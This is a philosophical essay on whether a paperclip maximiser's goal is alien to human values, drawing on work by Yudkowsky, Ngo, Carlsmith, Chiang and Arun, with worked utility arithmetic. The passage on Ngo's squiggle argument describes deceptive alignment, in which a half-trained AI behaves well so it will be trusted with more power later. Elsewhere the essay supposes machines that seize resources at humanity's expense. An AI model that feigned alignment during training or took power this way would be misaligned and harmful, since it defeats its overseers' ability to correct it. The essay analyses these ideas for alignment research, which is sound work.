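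The reasoning behind it is that most details don't matter from a distance. A balloon contains a vast number of gas molecules, each with its own position and speed, but someone across the room who wants to know whether it will burst needs only a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature. Any mind, whatever it was made of, would find the same quantities useful for predicting the balloon's effects on distant things. If most of the world is like this, there are a limited number of good summaries, and minds that learn efficiently will tend to find them.

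The hypothesis predicts that an alien studying the Earth would end up with a concept of trees. Skade thinks that it works less well for love and laughter, which would be harder to learn for a mind without the brain circuits for them, and that kindness, helpfulness and honour may also be less natural than they seem to us. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides concepts slightly differently, predicting that advanced machines will probably keep roughly our concepts of things we can see, such as tables and dogs, but will invent new ones in physics and mathematics, where people have often replaced their own. It is also hard to be confident about concepts that people invented for a particular purpose, such as the pawn, which nobody would need without chess.

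Paperclips are grouped partly by physical resemblance, as dogs are, and partly by what people use them for, as pawns are. An alien that sorted through our rubbish would soon notice many bent wires of nearly the same shape, and would find a word for them useful. It might take much longer to work out that they were for holding paper, and until then it would have little reason to put triangular plastic paperclips in the same category.

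If the hypothesis is true, it should be easier to tell a machine what to pursue and to find out what it is pursuing. But two minds can have the same concept and opposite goals. A doctor and a poisoner both need to know accurately what dose is fatal, though the doctor wants to avoid it and the poisoner wants to give it.

Natural concepts don't guarantee a natural goal either. A clipple can be defined using only "paperclip", "staple" and "2100", which are all reasonable concepts. Skade describes an AI in which one part models the world and another, the critic, learns to predict which outputs human judges will reward. The first part might have clean concepts like ours, but the critic only has to combine them in some way that predicts rewards, so Skade thinks it may end up with "a messy kludge of patterns". It might begin by checking whether the user is likely to say "great" or "amazing", then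 add more patterns as training continues. Someone who examined the network to find its goal might understand every pattern and still be unable to say what they had in common.

### Networks and grandmasters

Comparing neural networks that different teams trained separately provides some evidence about shared concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave the same pictures to 78 vision networks. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that each network represented as most similar to it, then measured how much the networks' lists overlapped. Networks that were better at a range of visual tasks tended to agree more with one another.

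They also compared vision networks given the pictures with language models given the captions. Better language models tended to match the vision networks more closely, but the overlap between their lists of ten neighbours reached only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. Guessing ten neighbours from about a thousand pictures would give roughly 0.01, so the networks clearly had something in common, but more than four-fifths of the neighbours still differed. The researchers said they did not know whether the score showed strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

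An embedding model turns a passage of writing into a long list of numbers, and two such models normally turn the same passage into lists that look nothing alike. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris trained a system to translate one model's lists into another's without showing it any passage in both forms. For the best pairs of models, the translations had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the second model's own lists, on a measure where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. Such translation would be very hard unless the two models had arranged their material in much the same way.

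Both results support the natural abstraction hypothesis, but neither is a strong test of it. The language and embedding models learned from human writing, and people took the photographs and wrote the captions. The networks may represent things similarly because they were all trained on what people chose to record. Skade adds that researchers can recognise some features inside networks, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but still can't interpret many others. Either they haven't found the right way to look, or the networks use different categories from ours.

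AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned much less from human beings. It started with the rules and learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Tom McGrath and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside it that human players might not have.

They searched for patterns in the network's internal activity that went with choosing one plan over another. To find new ideas, they kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's own games than of human ones. They then tested whether an idea could be taught. They trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the idea, and checked whether that network chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. Finally, they recruited four leading grandmasters. Each tried to solve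 chess positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

There were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people could never learn a concept just because nobody has it yet. Skade points out that a physics student talking about voltage and current, which schools now teach, would have baffled someone from 500 years ago.

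The experiment could not have shown that people can learn every concept a machine has. The researchers discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network, so they never tested the most difficult ones on the grandmasters. The grandmasters also already shared AlphaZero's goal of winning at chess, and learned better ways to pursue it. A machine with an unfamiliar final goal might be able to teach us the concept behind it in the same way, but we would still have no more wish to pursue that goal than to collect clipples.

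### When the concepts change

A mind that keeps learning will sometimes have to give up the concepts used to state its goal. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes changing one's mind about whether a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido, from changing one's mind about whether a whole class of things exists, such as dogs. The second kind could be dangerous if a machine had safety rules about human beings and came to believe that there were no such things.

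In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If a phlogiston maximiser built at that time had later learned about oxygen and concluded that phlogiston does not exist, every outcome would have scored zero, and the machine would have had no reason to choose one action over another. It might instead have adopted the nearest available target, but chemists could not have told it which one, because some of what they had said about phlogiston fits the absence of oxygen and some fits hydrogen.

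A paperclip maximiser is less vulnerable, because most discoveries are likely to leave the concept of a paperclip intact. When physicists found that steel is made of atoms with a lot of space between them, nobody concluded that there were no paperclips. The clipple maximiser would have more trouble because, according to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events have already happened. If a factory is ten light-years from Earth, someone on Earth and someone passing Earth at a tenth of the speed of light will disagree by about a year over what it was making when the year 2100 began here. Some of its paperclips might be clipples for one of them and not for the other.

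Even the ordinary paperclip goal is ambiguous. Yudkowsky's formula adds up the seconds that each paperclip lasts, but under relativity that number depends on which clock is used. On a ship travelling at 87% of the speed of light, time passes at about half the rate it does on Earth, so a paperclip that rusts away after ten years on board lasts about twenty years by Earth's clocks. A machine that used Earth's clocks would have a reason to launch its paperclips into space at very high speed, which a machine that used each paperclip's own clock would lack. A designer who had never heard of relativity would not have known that the goal needed to specify a clock.

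Bostrom's argument that an agent will protect its goal doesn't help here, because the machine would have to judge the two answers by its present standards, which don't cover moving clocks. The problem is much like Goodman's, since both versions of the goal agree on every case so far. Lewis would probably say that a paperclip's own clock is the more natural choice, because it depends only on the paperclip. A human interpreter might be entitled to presume that, but the machine would do whatever its design led it to do.

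People have to revise their concepts too, and they can often make progress by asking why they cared in the first place. For most of history, someone who had permanently stopped breathing was dead. Then ventilators kept bodies breathing after the brain had stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed permanent coma as a new criterion of death. People could argue about the proposal by asking what had mattered to them about being alive, such as the ability to think, feel or recognise their families. The paperclip maximiser cannot choose between its two clocks in that way, because it never had a reason for wanting paperclips to last.

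## Whether single-mindedness makes the goal inhuman

Someone who wanted paperclips the way people want most things would buy a few boxes and move on to something else. A paperclip maximiser has only one final goal and will always pursue it. No amount is enough, it never gets bored, and it never gives up a paperclip except to get more paperclips. Perhaps this way of wanting is much more foreign to people than the desire for paperclips itself.

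We can test whether single-mindedness makes the goal inhuman by imagining people who want paperclips but also care about other things. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a sect of humans who are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, but who mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They fill their back gardens with boxes of them, and the richer members own warehouses. Carlsmith thinks a liberal society should regard this as their own business, as it does when someone collects stamps or gets drunk and watches trashy television.

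Most people could live next door to the sect without much trouble, even though its members need not be moderate about paperclips. A member who inherited a fortune might well spend it on more and more warehouses. Members leave their neighbours' property alone because it belongs to somebody else, not because they have enough paperclips.

### Collectors and obsessives

Collectors usually want a range of different items rather than as many items as possible. Somebody with nine copies of the same stamp would swap eight of them for eight different ones. The maximiser would give up paperclips only if it expected to end up with more. Hoarders mostly have trouble throwing things away, and few try to manufacture more of what they hoard. They may still seem closer to the maximiser than collectors do, since some fill their houses until they can't reach their beds.

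Charles Darwin spent most of eight years studying barnacles. Six years in, he told his cousin that he hated a barnacle as no man ever had before. He also had four more children in those years and took a water cure for his health. Even his most single-minded project competed with other things he wanted, including finishing it and getting on with his book about species.

Obsession can be much worse for a person than single-mindedness is for a paperclip maximiser. Someone who washes their hands for five hours a day usually wishes they could stop. They still want to see their friends and keep their job, and they suffer because the washing gets in the way. The maximiser has no such conflict, because it could spend a billion years bending wire without missing anything it cares about.

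### Strawberry fields

In his 2017 BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that this kind of single-mindedness is already familiar. He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI tasked with picking strawberries. As the AI improves itself, it decides that the best way to maximise its output is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields.

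Chiang says technology companies pursue their goals with "monomaniacal focus, oblivious to the possibility of negative consequences". He says every start-up would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. He thinks technologists expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they themselves cannot conceive of moderation as a virtue.

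According to Chiang, the strawberry picker lacks insight, a psychologist's term for recognising one's own condition. Nearly every adult has at some time asked whether what they were doing was a good idea. The people who run companies can do this too, but he says capitalism does not reward them for it.

A paperclip maximiser could have plenty of insight in the psychologist's sense, enough to write an accurate case history of itself. It would also keep checking whether its plans were good, because bad plans would produce fewer paperclips. Chiang says a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in its own best interests, but this assumes that it has interests besides strawberries. A man who works too much may step back and remember that he also wants to know his children, but the maximiser has no other desire to remember.

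The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted that firms and imaginary AIs are alike. He counted both as non-human optimisers, along with evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness, and politics, which optimises for electability. Human beings are the exception on his list. Facebook is made up entirely of people who know that others enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But Alexander denied that the likeness was a reason to dismiss fears about AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that the future will never contain fusion power. He also rejected Chiang's suggestion that technologists see their own attitudes in imaginary machines, partly because the worry began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and reached Silicon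 Valley later.

If Alexander is right, single-minded optimisation is unusual in a person but common in the world people live in. But real firms fit this description less well than he and Chiang suggest. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives several reasons. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution, or because of something else in their life. Employees who assassinated a rival's chief executive would take the legal risk, while their firm would get much of the benefit. Even tobacco companies are made up of people who might balk at becoming paperclips. Managers can also be lazy even when their firm faces competition. Few firms have set up internal markets in which staff bet on the firm's prospects, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

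Profit is also a means to other things. Shareholders want dividends so that they can buy things like houses and holidays, and a company that converted all of those things into money would leave them with nothing to buy. A firm's single-mindedness therefore depends on many people who have other goals, including its owners and the officials who can prosecute its directors. A paperclip maximiser has no owners to satisfy and no employees who might refuse to carry out its plans.

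### One want or a hundred

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that pessimists about AI rely on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". MIRI called this a common misconception and answered it with a statement by Yudkowsky. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes that statement with approval.

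Yudkowsky says people talk about a superintelligence that wants one thing because it makes the explanation easier. They can then discuss how many paperclips an action is likely to produce, without having to work out something like

2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1000 × giant mechanical clocks + …

and so on for a hundred more terms, which level off at different rates. In his view the results would be exactly the same, and the number of things the machine wants "bears zero relevance to anything". All that matters is that none of those things is a galaxy full of sentient beings who have fun and care about each other.

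Yudkowsky compares hoping that a machine with a hundred wants is more likely to want something good to hoping that a hundred monkeys will type out Shakespeare when one has failed. He adds that monkeys who typed according to the frequencies of three-letter sequences in English would have a far better chance and would still fail. He means this as a warning to people who expect AI to acquire human values from human writing. But the comparison assumes that good values are about as improbable as a complete play, which those people doubt.

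Yudkowsky also argues that we would seem monomaniacal about "human stuff" to a being that, rather like the pebble sorters, cares only about heaps containing a prime number of dust specks. The being can't talk us into caring about its heaps because they aren't among the things we would ever consider, not because we concentrate so fiercely on our own concerns. It makes no difference to the being whether we want one other thing or thousands. Yudkowsky says people who call the maximiser monomaniacal have pictured a mutated human instead of an alien mind.

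He is right that the number of wants depends on how one counts them. One can count friendship, music and fair trials as three wants or as one want for human things, and the maximiser's goal as one want or as a separate want for each paperclip it might make. Still, the dust-heap being could notice a real difference between us and the maximiser without sharing anybody's values. It could offer a hungry man sandwiches and see what he would give up for each one. He might trade a concert ticket for the first sandwich, but not for the eleventh. The maximiser would give up as much for its eleventh paperclip as for its first, if both lasted equally long.

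### Dividing up the metal

We can calculate when extra wants would make a difference. Suppose a machine has 100 units of metal. A paperclip takes one unit and a staple takes two. If it makes *c* paperclips and *s* staples, and uses all the metal for them, then

*c* + 2*s* = 100

Suppose a machine values paperclips and staples equally, so that *U* = *c* + *s*, where *c* and *s* are the numbers of each. A unit of metal adds 1 to the score as a paperclip but only ½ as part of a staple, so the machine turns 100 units of metal into 100 paperclips. Anyone who watched it would take it for a paperclip maximiser, because it values staples but never makes one.

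Now suppose that *U* = ln *c* + ln *s*, where ln is the natural logarithm. This function rises more and more slowly, so going from 50 paperclips to 100 adds only as much as going from one to two. Economists call this diminishing returns. One more paperclip adds about 1/*c* to the score. One more staple adds about 1/*s* but uses twice as much metal, so it adds 1/(2*s*) per unit. The machine can do no better once these are equal, which gives

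1/*c* = 1/(2*s*), so *c* = 2*s*

It makes 50 paperclips and 25 staples. Half the metal goes to each, and people still get nothing.

Finally, suppose the machine cares slightly about people. Let *w* be human welfare, and let one unit of metal provide one unit of welfare:

*U* = ln *c* + ln *s* + 0.01 ln *w*

With logarithms like these, each item's share of the metal is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. People get 0.01/2.01 of the metal, or about 0.5%. In a galaxy with 100 billion stars, the machine would set aside about 500 million stars for people, even though it gave people only a hundredth of the weight it gave staples.

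Giving the first machine the same concern for people would not help them. If *U* = *c* + *s* + 0.01*w*, a unit of metal adds a hundred times as much to *U* when it is made into paperclips as when it is spent on people, so people get nothing. They would still get nothing if their weight were 0.99. So how many things a machine wants matters much less than whether our welfare is one of them and whether returns diminish.

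Diminishing returns don't change what a machine with only one goal does. Suppose its utility is *U* = ln *c*, where *c* is the number of paperclips, and it has enough metal for 100. Each new paperclip adds less utility than the last, but the machine has no other use for the metal, so it still makes all 100.

The half per cent also depends on the fact that ln *w* falls without limit as *w* approaches zero, so the machine would do almost anything to avoid leaving people with nothing. Suppose the last term were 0.01 ln(1 + *w*), which is zero when people get nothing. The first unit of metal spent on people would then add about 0.01 to the score. With 50 paperclips already made, the same unit would add about 0.02 as another paperclip, so the machine would spend nothing on people. With 1,000 units of metal, it would spend about 4 on them. A machine that cared about us in this way would spend metal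 on us only once it had plenty, and in the usual story it starts with little and gets more at our expense.

Even then, the metal would go on whatever the machine counted as human welfare, which might not involve any human being now alive.

A machine with several wants can come to look single-minded if their returns diminish at different rates. Suppose that *U* = ln *c* + √*s*. Square roots rise faster than logarithms when the numbers are large. With 100 units of metal, the machine would use about a quarter of it for paperclips, but with a million units it would use less than 0.3% for paperclips and nearly all the rest for staples. Amodei's phrase would then describe the machine's use of metal quite well, although it would be a poor description of its wants.

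All these machines are maximisers, whatever their goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* attributes what it calls zealotry to utility maximisation rather than to having goals as such. A system can have a goal, in the sense that it tends to bring something about in many circumstances, without taking every opportunity to do so. People often have goals of this kind. For example, someone can sincerely want to learn Italian for thirty years without ever studying it.

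### A universe full of pleasure

Some philosophers have nevertheless held that we should produce as much as possible of one thing. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, which many utilitarians take to be pleasure minus pain. Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian, because each would fill the universe with a single pattern. For the utilitarian, the pattern is hedonium, an imaginary material that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human bodies use the same atoms much less efficiently, so in theory a utilitarian with enough power would turn us into hedonium.

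The arithmetic is much the same too. Yudkowsky's formula adds up the seconds that each paperclip lasts, and a simple utilitarian formula would add up the seconds that each pleasure lasts, multiplied by its intensity. No amount of pleasure would satisfy the utilitarian, who would be as willing to gamble with happy lives as the maximiser is with paperclips.

A utilitarian could fairly reply that anybody can see the point of pleasure, but this defends the choice of goal rather than the single-minded pursuit of it. They could also say that real utilitarians keep their promises and look after their families, because human beings with limited knowledge do more good that way. That is true of most of them, but a weak paperclip maximiser would also keep its promises for as long as doing so led to more paperclips.

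Many people find the prospect of hedonium horrifying and treat it as an objection to utilitarianism. If a goal can seem inhuman even when its object is pleasure, some of what disturbs us about the paperclip maximiser is unrelated to paperclips. But humans invented utilitarianism and some believe it, so humans can conceive of a limitless goal, though we lack a clear example of a person who has lived by one.

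Carlsmith thinks the utilitarian and the maximiser both lack niceness, by which he means giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. He discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens, whose society has something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter all the aliens to escape.

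Carlsmith changes the aliens to peaceful paperclippers, who don't suffer but aren't very happy either, and who spend everything they have on paperclips. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, even though he likes fun much more than paperclips. A total utilitarian with enough power would convert their factories. The members of the paperclip sect would presumably leave somebody else's factory alone, since they respect other people's property. Because they care about something besides paperclips, they are not paperclip maximisers by the strict definition, even if paperclips are the only thing any of them ever wants to buy.

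### Boredom

People often stop doing things because they are bored. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except the desire to avoid repetition. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it forever, across all the space it can reach.

This mind wants more than one thing. It might care about love, discovery and jokes, and the experience it chooses might contain all three. But if the billionth replay is as good as the first, the mind has no reason to switch to the second-best experience. Boredom makes each repetition worth less than the one before, much like the logarithms in the metal example, so a different experience can become the better choice.

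A paperclip maximiser that never tried a new method would probably make fewer paperclips, which might suggest that any intelligent machine needs something like boredom to avoid getting stuck. Yudkowsky agrees that a maximiser would explore, but thinks most maximisers would do so only while it helped them make more paperclips. A machine that planned to build a million factories might test fifty designs first. Once another test seemed likely to reduce the total number of paperclips, the machine would use the best design it had found for all million factories. A person, by contrast, would still want variety after finding the best possible dinner.

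In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the three things that matter most for a good future, and says we might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just a few such traits. He also notes that human boredom is selective, since nobody would want to get bored with breathing. This selectivity extends to less bodily activities, since small children ask for the same story every night and some people say the same prayers for seventy years.

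The maximiser might make paperclips much as we breathe, without ever feeling that it had done enough. But we don't mind breathing all day because we are busy with other things, while the maximiser has nothing else it would rather do.

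## Whether simplicity or worthlessness makes the goal alien

People rarely simplify their goals until only one is left, but a very intelligent machine might come close. In July 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described how this could happen. He was trying to put Yudkowsky's ideas into terms that made sense to him, and did not claim to endorse the result himself or that Yudkowsky would. The machine in his argument becomes a squiggle maximiser, though it may have other goals too. His squiggles can be any very low-level pattern that is meaningless to humans.

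A simple goal need not be alien, since keeping warm is a simple goal. But if the argument works, whatever makes a machine's goals simpler might also make them alien, by removing everything that people could recognise in them.

### From compression to squiggles

Ngo makes three claims:

1. As agents become more intelligent, they compress their representations of the world.
2. The simplest goals resemble squiggle maximisation.
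3. So increasingly intelligent AIs will tend towards squiggle maximisation.

Ngo's first claim is that a superintelligence is likely to have highly compressed representations, however it is trained. He takes intelligence to be largely the ability to find and use patterns, and finding a pattern reduces how much needs to be remembered. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can remember a cat and a few odd details instead of the colour of every pixel. A scientific law does the same for a mass of observations.

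But an agent can compress a goal without changing it. A zip file, for example, is smaller than the original document but preserves every word. Ngo's argument requires compression that discards detail, as when a photograph is saved as a smaller, less detailed file. An agent often has good reason to simplify its beliefs this way, because simple theories tend to predict new cases better. A goal doesn't predict anything, so the agent has less to gain by simplifying it. Ngo himself considered in a later post whether agents might compress their goals much less than their beliefs.

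The second claim depends on what Ngo calls decomposable goals. Imagine 100 rooms, each of which either contains a squiggle or doesn't. A decomposable goal scores each room separately and adds up the results:

*U* = *u*(*x*₁) + *u*(*x*₂) + … + *u*(*x*₁₀₀)

Here *x*₁ records whether there is a squiggle in the first room, and so on. Specifying this goal takes only two numbers, the score for a room with a squiggle and the score for a room without one. A goal that depended arbitrarily on the whole combination of rooms would need a separate score for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰ numbers.

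Ngo also expects simple goals to cover a lot of space. The goal "as many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room, including whether the doorway is part of it. Our future light cone is easier to define because physics already defines it. Ngo first argued that the simplest goals would have no bounds at all, but changed this after another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational choice.

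However, a short goal isn't always decomposable. Nobody could apply "Make as many different kinds of thing as possible" room by room, because a squiggle in the second room adds nothing if the first room already has one like it. A machine with this goal would make the universe extremely varied. One reader of Ngo's post thought that a sophisticated agent might care more about abstract computations than physical objects, and so would fill space with computers.

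A goal that gives every outcome the same score is simpler still. If compression went on for long enough, it would produce a machine with no reason to do anything. Ngo could answer that developers would never keep such a machine, because it would be useless. But then a goal's survival depends partly on its usefulness, and the goals that survive might be more complicated than squiggles.

The third claim needs an explanation of why training would not prevent all this, since developers reward machines for doing what people want. Ngo's explanation is deceptive alignment. Suppose a half-trained AI knows it is in training and wants something its developers would object to. It might behave well so that people will trust it and give it more power later. Almost any far-reaching goal would give it the same reason to behave well, so rewards would no longer favour one goal over another. Developers also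 use regularisation, a pressure during training towards simpler networks. If the machine acts the same way whatever it wants, regularisation could gradually replace a complicated goal with a simple one. Even a machine that began with good goals could end up with terrible ones without changing its conduct along the way.

However, a machine that passes for helpful must have an accurate concept of what its users want, and it could use that concept as its goal with very little added complexity. A deceptive machine that wants squiggles needs the same concept, a separate goal, and some reasoning to get from wanting squiggles to answering a question about tax. If regularisation favours the simplest network overall, it may well favour the honest machine.

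Ngo thinks reflection could simplify goals too. In *Value systematization*, an earlier post, he describes how an agent may come to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarians do this when they decide that honesty and kindness matter because they promote welfare. Some then define welfare by a long list of good things. Others define it as the satisfaction of preferences, which removes the list but counts a pointless preference as much as any other. Hedonistic utilitarians keep only pleasure, and the most extreme of them would like to fill the universe with hedonium. Ngo suggests that squiggle maximisers would have much the same motivation, but for something that hardly anyone else finds appealing.

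This would make it fairly easy to understand how the machine came to want squiggles, even if nobody could see the point of them. But people also reason in the opposite direction, as when they treat hedonium as an objection to utilitarianism. Someone who values honesty for its own sake will think a theory that treats it only as a means has left something out, and a machine with complicated goals might likewise refuse to simplify them.

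### Giant clocks and solar systems of nickel

Yudkowsky replied under Ngo's post that it did not matter whether squiggles were small and simple, and that they could just as well be giant mechanical clocks. The important point for him was that squiggles and paperclips are "of no value even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective on value".

He then qualified this a little. He thinks small squiggles are likelier than chance would suggest, but because they score more per gram, not because of compression. He compares this to buying cookies that cost a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, which leaves more money for other kinds of fun. But none of his conclusions depends on this point, and he says that nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be no more valuable.

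Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said "maybe 1:3 against", or 25%, but he had never considered the question before that day and thought he might be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. That makes the estimate very uncertain. If the odds are wrong by up to a factor of ten, the probability could be anywhere from about 3% to 77%, and if they are wrong by up to a factor of a hundred, it could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 97%.

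Ngo also said that clocks are not very complicated, and asked whether the machine's goals might be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how to organise civilisation. Yudkowsky said he would not be shocked if they were far more complicated than ours. Training might give a machine new preferences much faster than evolution and experience gave us ours, and many of them might survive when the machine reflected on them. He thought it much less likely that the preferences would survive reflection than that training would produce them. Alternatively, a lot of strange, detailed noise might get into the machine's first attempts at reflection and stay there.

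A goal like that would be the opposite of what Ngo's argument predicts, but Yudkowsky would consider it just as bad. His view requires only that most of the things a machine might want, simple or complicated, would be worthless. This is a much weaker claim than saying that machines develop simpler goals as they become more intelligent.

### Worthless to whom

Worthlessness is a third possible explanation of what makes the paperclip goal alien, besides simplicity and incomprehensibility. Someone with a cosmopolitan standpoint values strange minds and ways of life as well as human ones, and might be delighted to learn that the next galaxy belonged to intelligent octopuses who composed symphonies of smells. Yudkowsky thinks that even this person would find nothing to be pleased about in a galaxy of paperclips.

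Whether a goal has worth is a separate question from whether people can see its point or find it foreign. Caligula could explain what he enjoys about other people's suffering, but a world arranged to suit him would be horrible. A man who spends his life trying to own more doorknobs than his brother has a thoroughly human goal, though very little would be lost if he failed. The octopuses' symphonies might be worth a great deal even if no human could tell a good one from a bad one. If paperclips are worthless, that is a reason to stop somebody from filling the galaxy with them, but it doesn't show that the goal is far from human ones.

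Giant clocks are a hard case for Yudkowsky because people admire them. Engineers have been building one inside a mountain in Texas that they hope will run for 10,000 years and encourage visitors to think about the distant future. A galaxy of clocks without visitors could not do that, but it might still be beautiful. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. By 1912 he had changed his mind and thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some consciousness.

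On Moore's earlier view, a galaxy of handsome clocks would be worth something, and a galaxy of paperclips might be too, if the retired toolmaker is right about their design. Yudkowsky's verdict is easier to defend on Moore's later view, which holds that size and workmanship make no difference if nobody is there.

Identical units of pleasure are a hard case for the opposite reason. They would be as tiny, simple and endlessly repeated as squiggles, yet many people who would see no value in a galaxy of paperclips would see some in a galaxy of pleasure.

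According to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Bostrom proposed a compromise in case hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be the true morality. We would let nearly the whole accessible universe become hedonium and keep the Milky Way for people and animals. This would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. It is hard to imagine a philosopher recommending the same compromise with paperclips. If hedonium is worth anything, small, simple and repetitive things are not always worthless.

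Yudkowsky would be unhappy with this future because of its endless repetition. Carlsmith notes that some of his own friends would welcome it, and that others would be content with wonderful experiences in a simulation that had no contact with reality. If Yudkowsky is right about value, these people are in effect paperclip maximisers relative to him.

### A civilisation that makes paperclips

The computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be surprisingly rich. In *Let's make paperclips!*, he points out that it would need extraordinary amounts of steel and energy, so its machines would have to do science, travel between planets and coordinate a huge enterprise. They might need play and art to keep thinking creatively. If the machines ran different software and competed, some might form lasting partnerships, and something like friendship or hatred could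 develop. They might wonder whether they could reach any iron beyond the solar system. Arun compares them to humans, who came to make music even though evolution in effect selected only for reproduction.

A cosmopolitan could well value this civilisation if anybody in it was conscious, which Arun leaves open. But she would be valuing what the machines did on the way to making paperclips, and she could be just as pleased if they never finished any. Evolution is also a poor guide to how long the music would last. Evolution cannot look ahead, so it can produce something as roundabout as an orchestra in the course of copying genes. A superintelligent maximiser would see that the instruments could be made into paperclips, and it would keep art only for as long as art led to more of them. Once it had used all the other matter it could reach, it would have no reason to spare the artists.

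Arun thinks the outcome depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing the goal. Without one, machines that put slightly more of their resources into copying themselves and slightly less into paperclips would gradually take over, and paperclip-making might survive only as an inherited habit. With one, the machines might cooperate like the cells in a body. Some would still go wrong, as cancer cells do, and a few might survive because removing them would take too many resources. On this account, a civilisation has more independent life in it when the paperclip goal is less strictly enforced. Arun accepts that a system indifferent to human life would be a catastrophe for humanity either way.

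A commenter on LessWrong went further, in response to a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about when an AI that did not share our values might still be morally valuable. The commenter did not find paperclip maximisers unrealistic, but thought they were "not really that bad". Christiano replied that this view was rare, and that if a universe of paperclips was halfway between extinction and flourishing, it would be nearly as important to avoid it. The commenter answered that they preferred flourishing but could be happy with either, and that paperclips would be pretty good if they were 99% of the way to flourishing.

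To compare these figures, let extinction be worth 0, flourishing 1 and a universe of paperclips *p*. The loss from getting paperclips instead of flourishing is then 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.5, that loss is half as large as the loss from extinction, which is still enormous. If *p* is 0.99, it is only a hundredth as large. The paperclips themselves could hardly be worth 99% of a universe full of people enjoying their lives, so the value would have to lie in the machine or in a civilisation like the one Arun describes. Christiano did agree that paperclips would be better than extinction.

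### Whether the cosmopolitan standpoint is only a human one

A paperclip maximiser that read Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo would learn only that one human places no value on paperclips, just as the maximiser places none on friendship. Perhaps the cosmopolitan standpoint is just a more tolerant human standpoint. Humans thought of it, and when we try to imagine strange but worthwhile lives, we tend to imagine creatures that make music, as we do.

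But a standpoint that humans invented doesn't have to favour humans. Humans also invented astronomy, and astronomers no longer put the Earth at the centre. A cosmopolitan can care about an octopus's happiness as much as her own, and an octopus with the same attitude could care about hers. The maximiser would not take this standpoint, because other minds matter to it only when they affect the number of paperclips. An intelligent agent therefore need not be cosmopolitan, but that doesn't show that the cosmopolitan standpoint is biased towards people.

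Yudkowsky thinks that a future that didn't inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth, and that even a small change to the description of worthwhile happiness could ruin the result. His reasoning is that two sets of values can agree about every ordinary case and still disagree completely about what to do with unlimited power. Carlsmith raises the problem that this also happens between people. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. They would agree about most things in daily life, but if they could rearrange the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian would prefer it to be empty.

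Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might have the same problem, since each might see the other's hedonium as worthless. Someone who distrusted every difference in values would have to distrust her own future self, whose values might change after reading a book. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks many people with such power would create something far better than paperclips. But he thinks anyone who expects small differences to be disastrous in an AI should explain why they would be harmless between humans.

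Yudkowsky's claim about paperclips does not depend on such an exacting standard. If only a future that matched my values exactly could be worth anything, nearly every future would be worthless, including most of those that other people would choose, and a future of paperclips would not be special. Under a more generous standard, hedonium, Arun's machines and the octopuses can all have value, while a heap of metal that nobody enjoys or cares about still has none.

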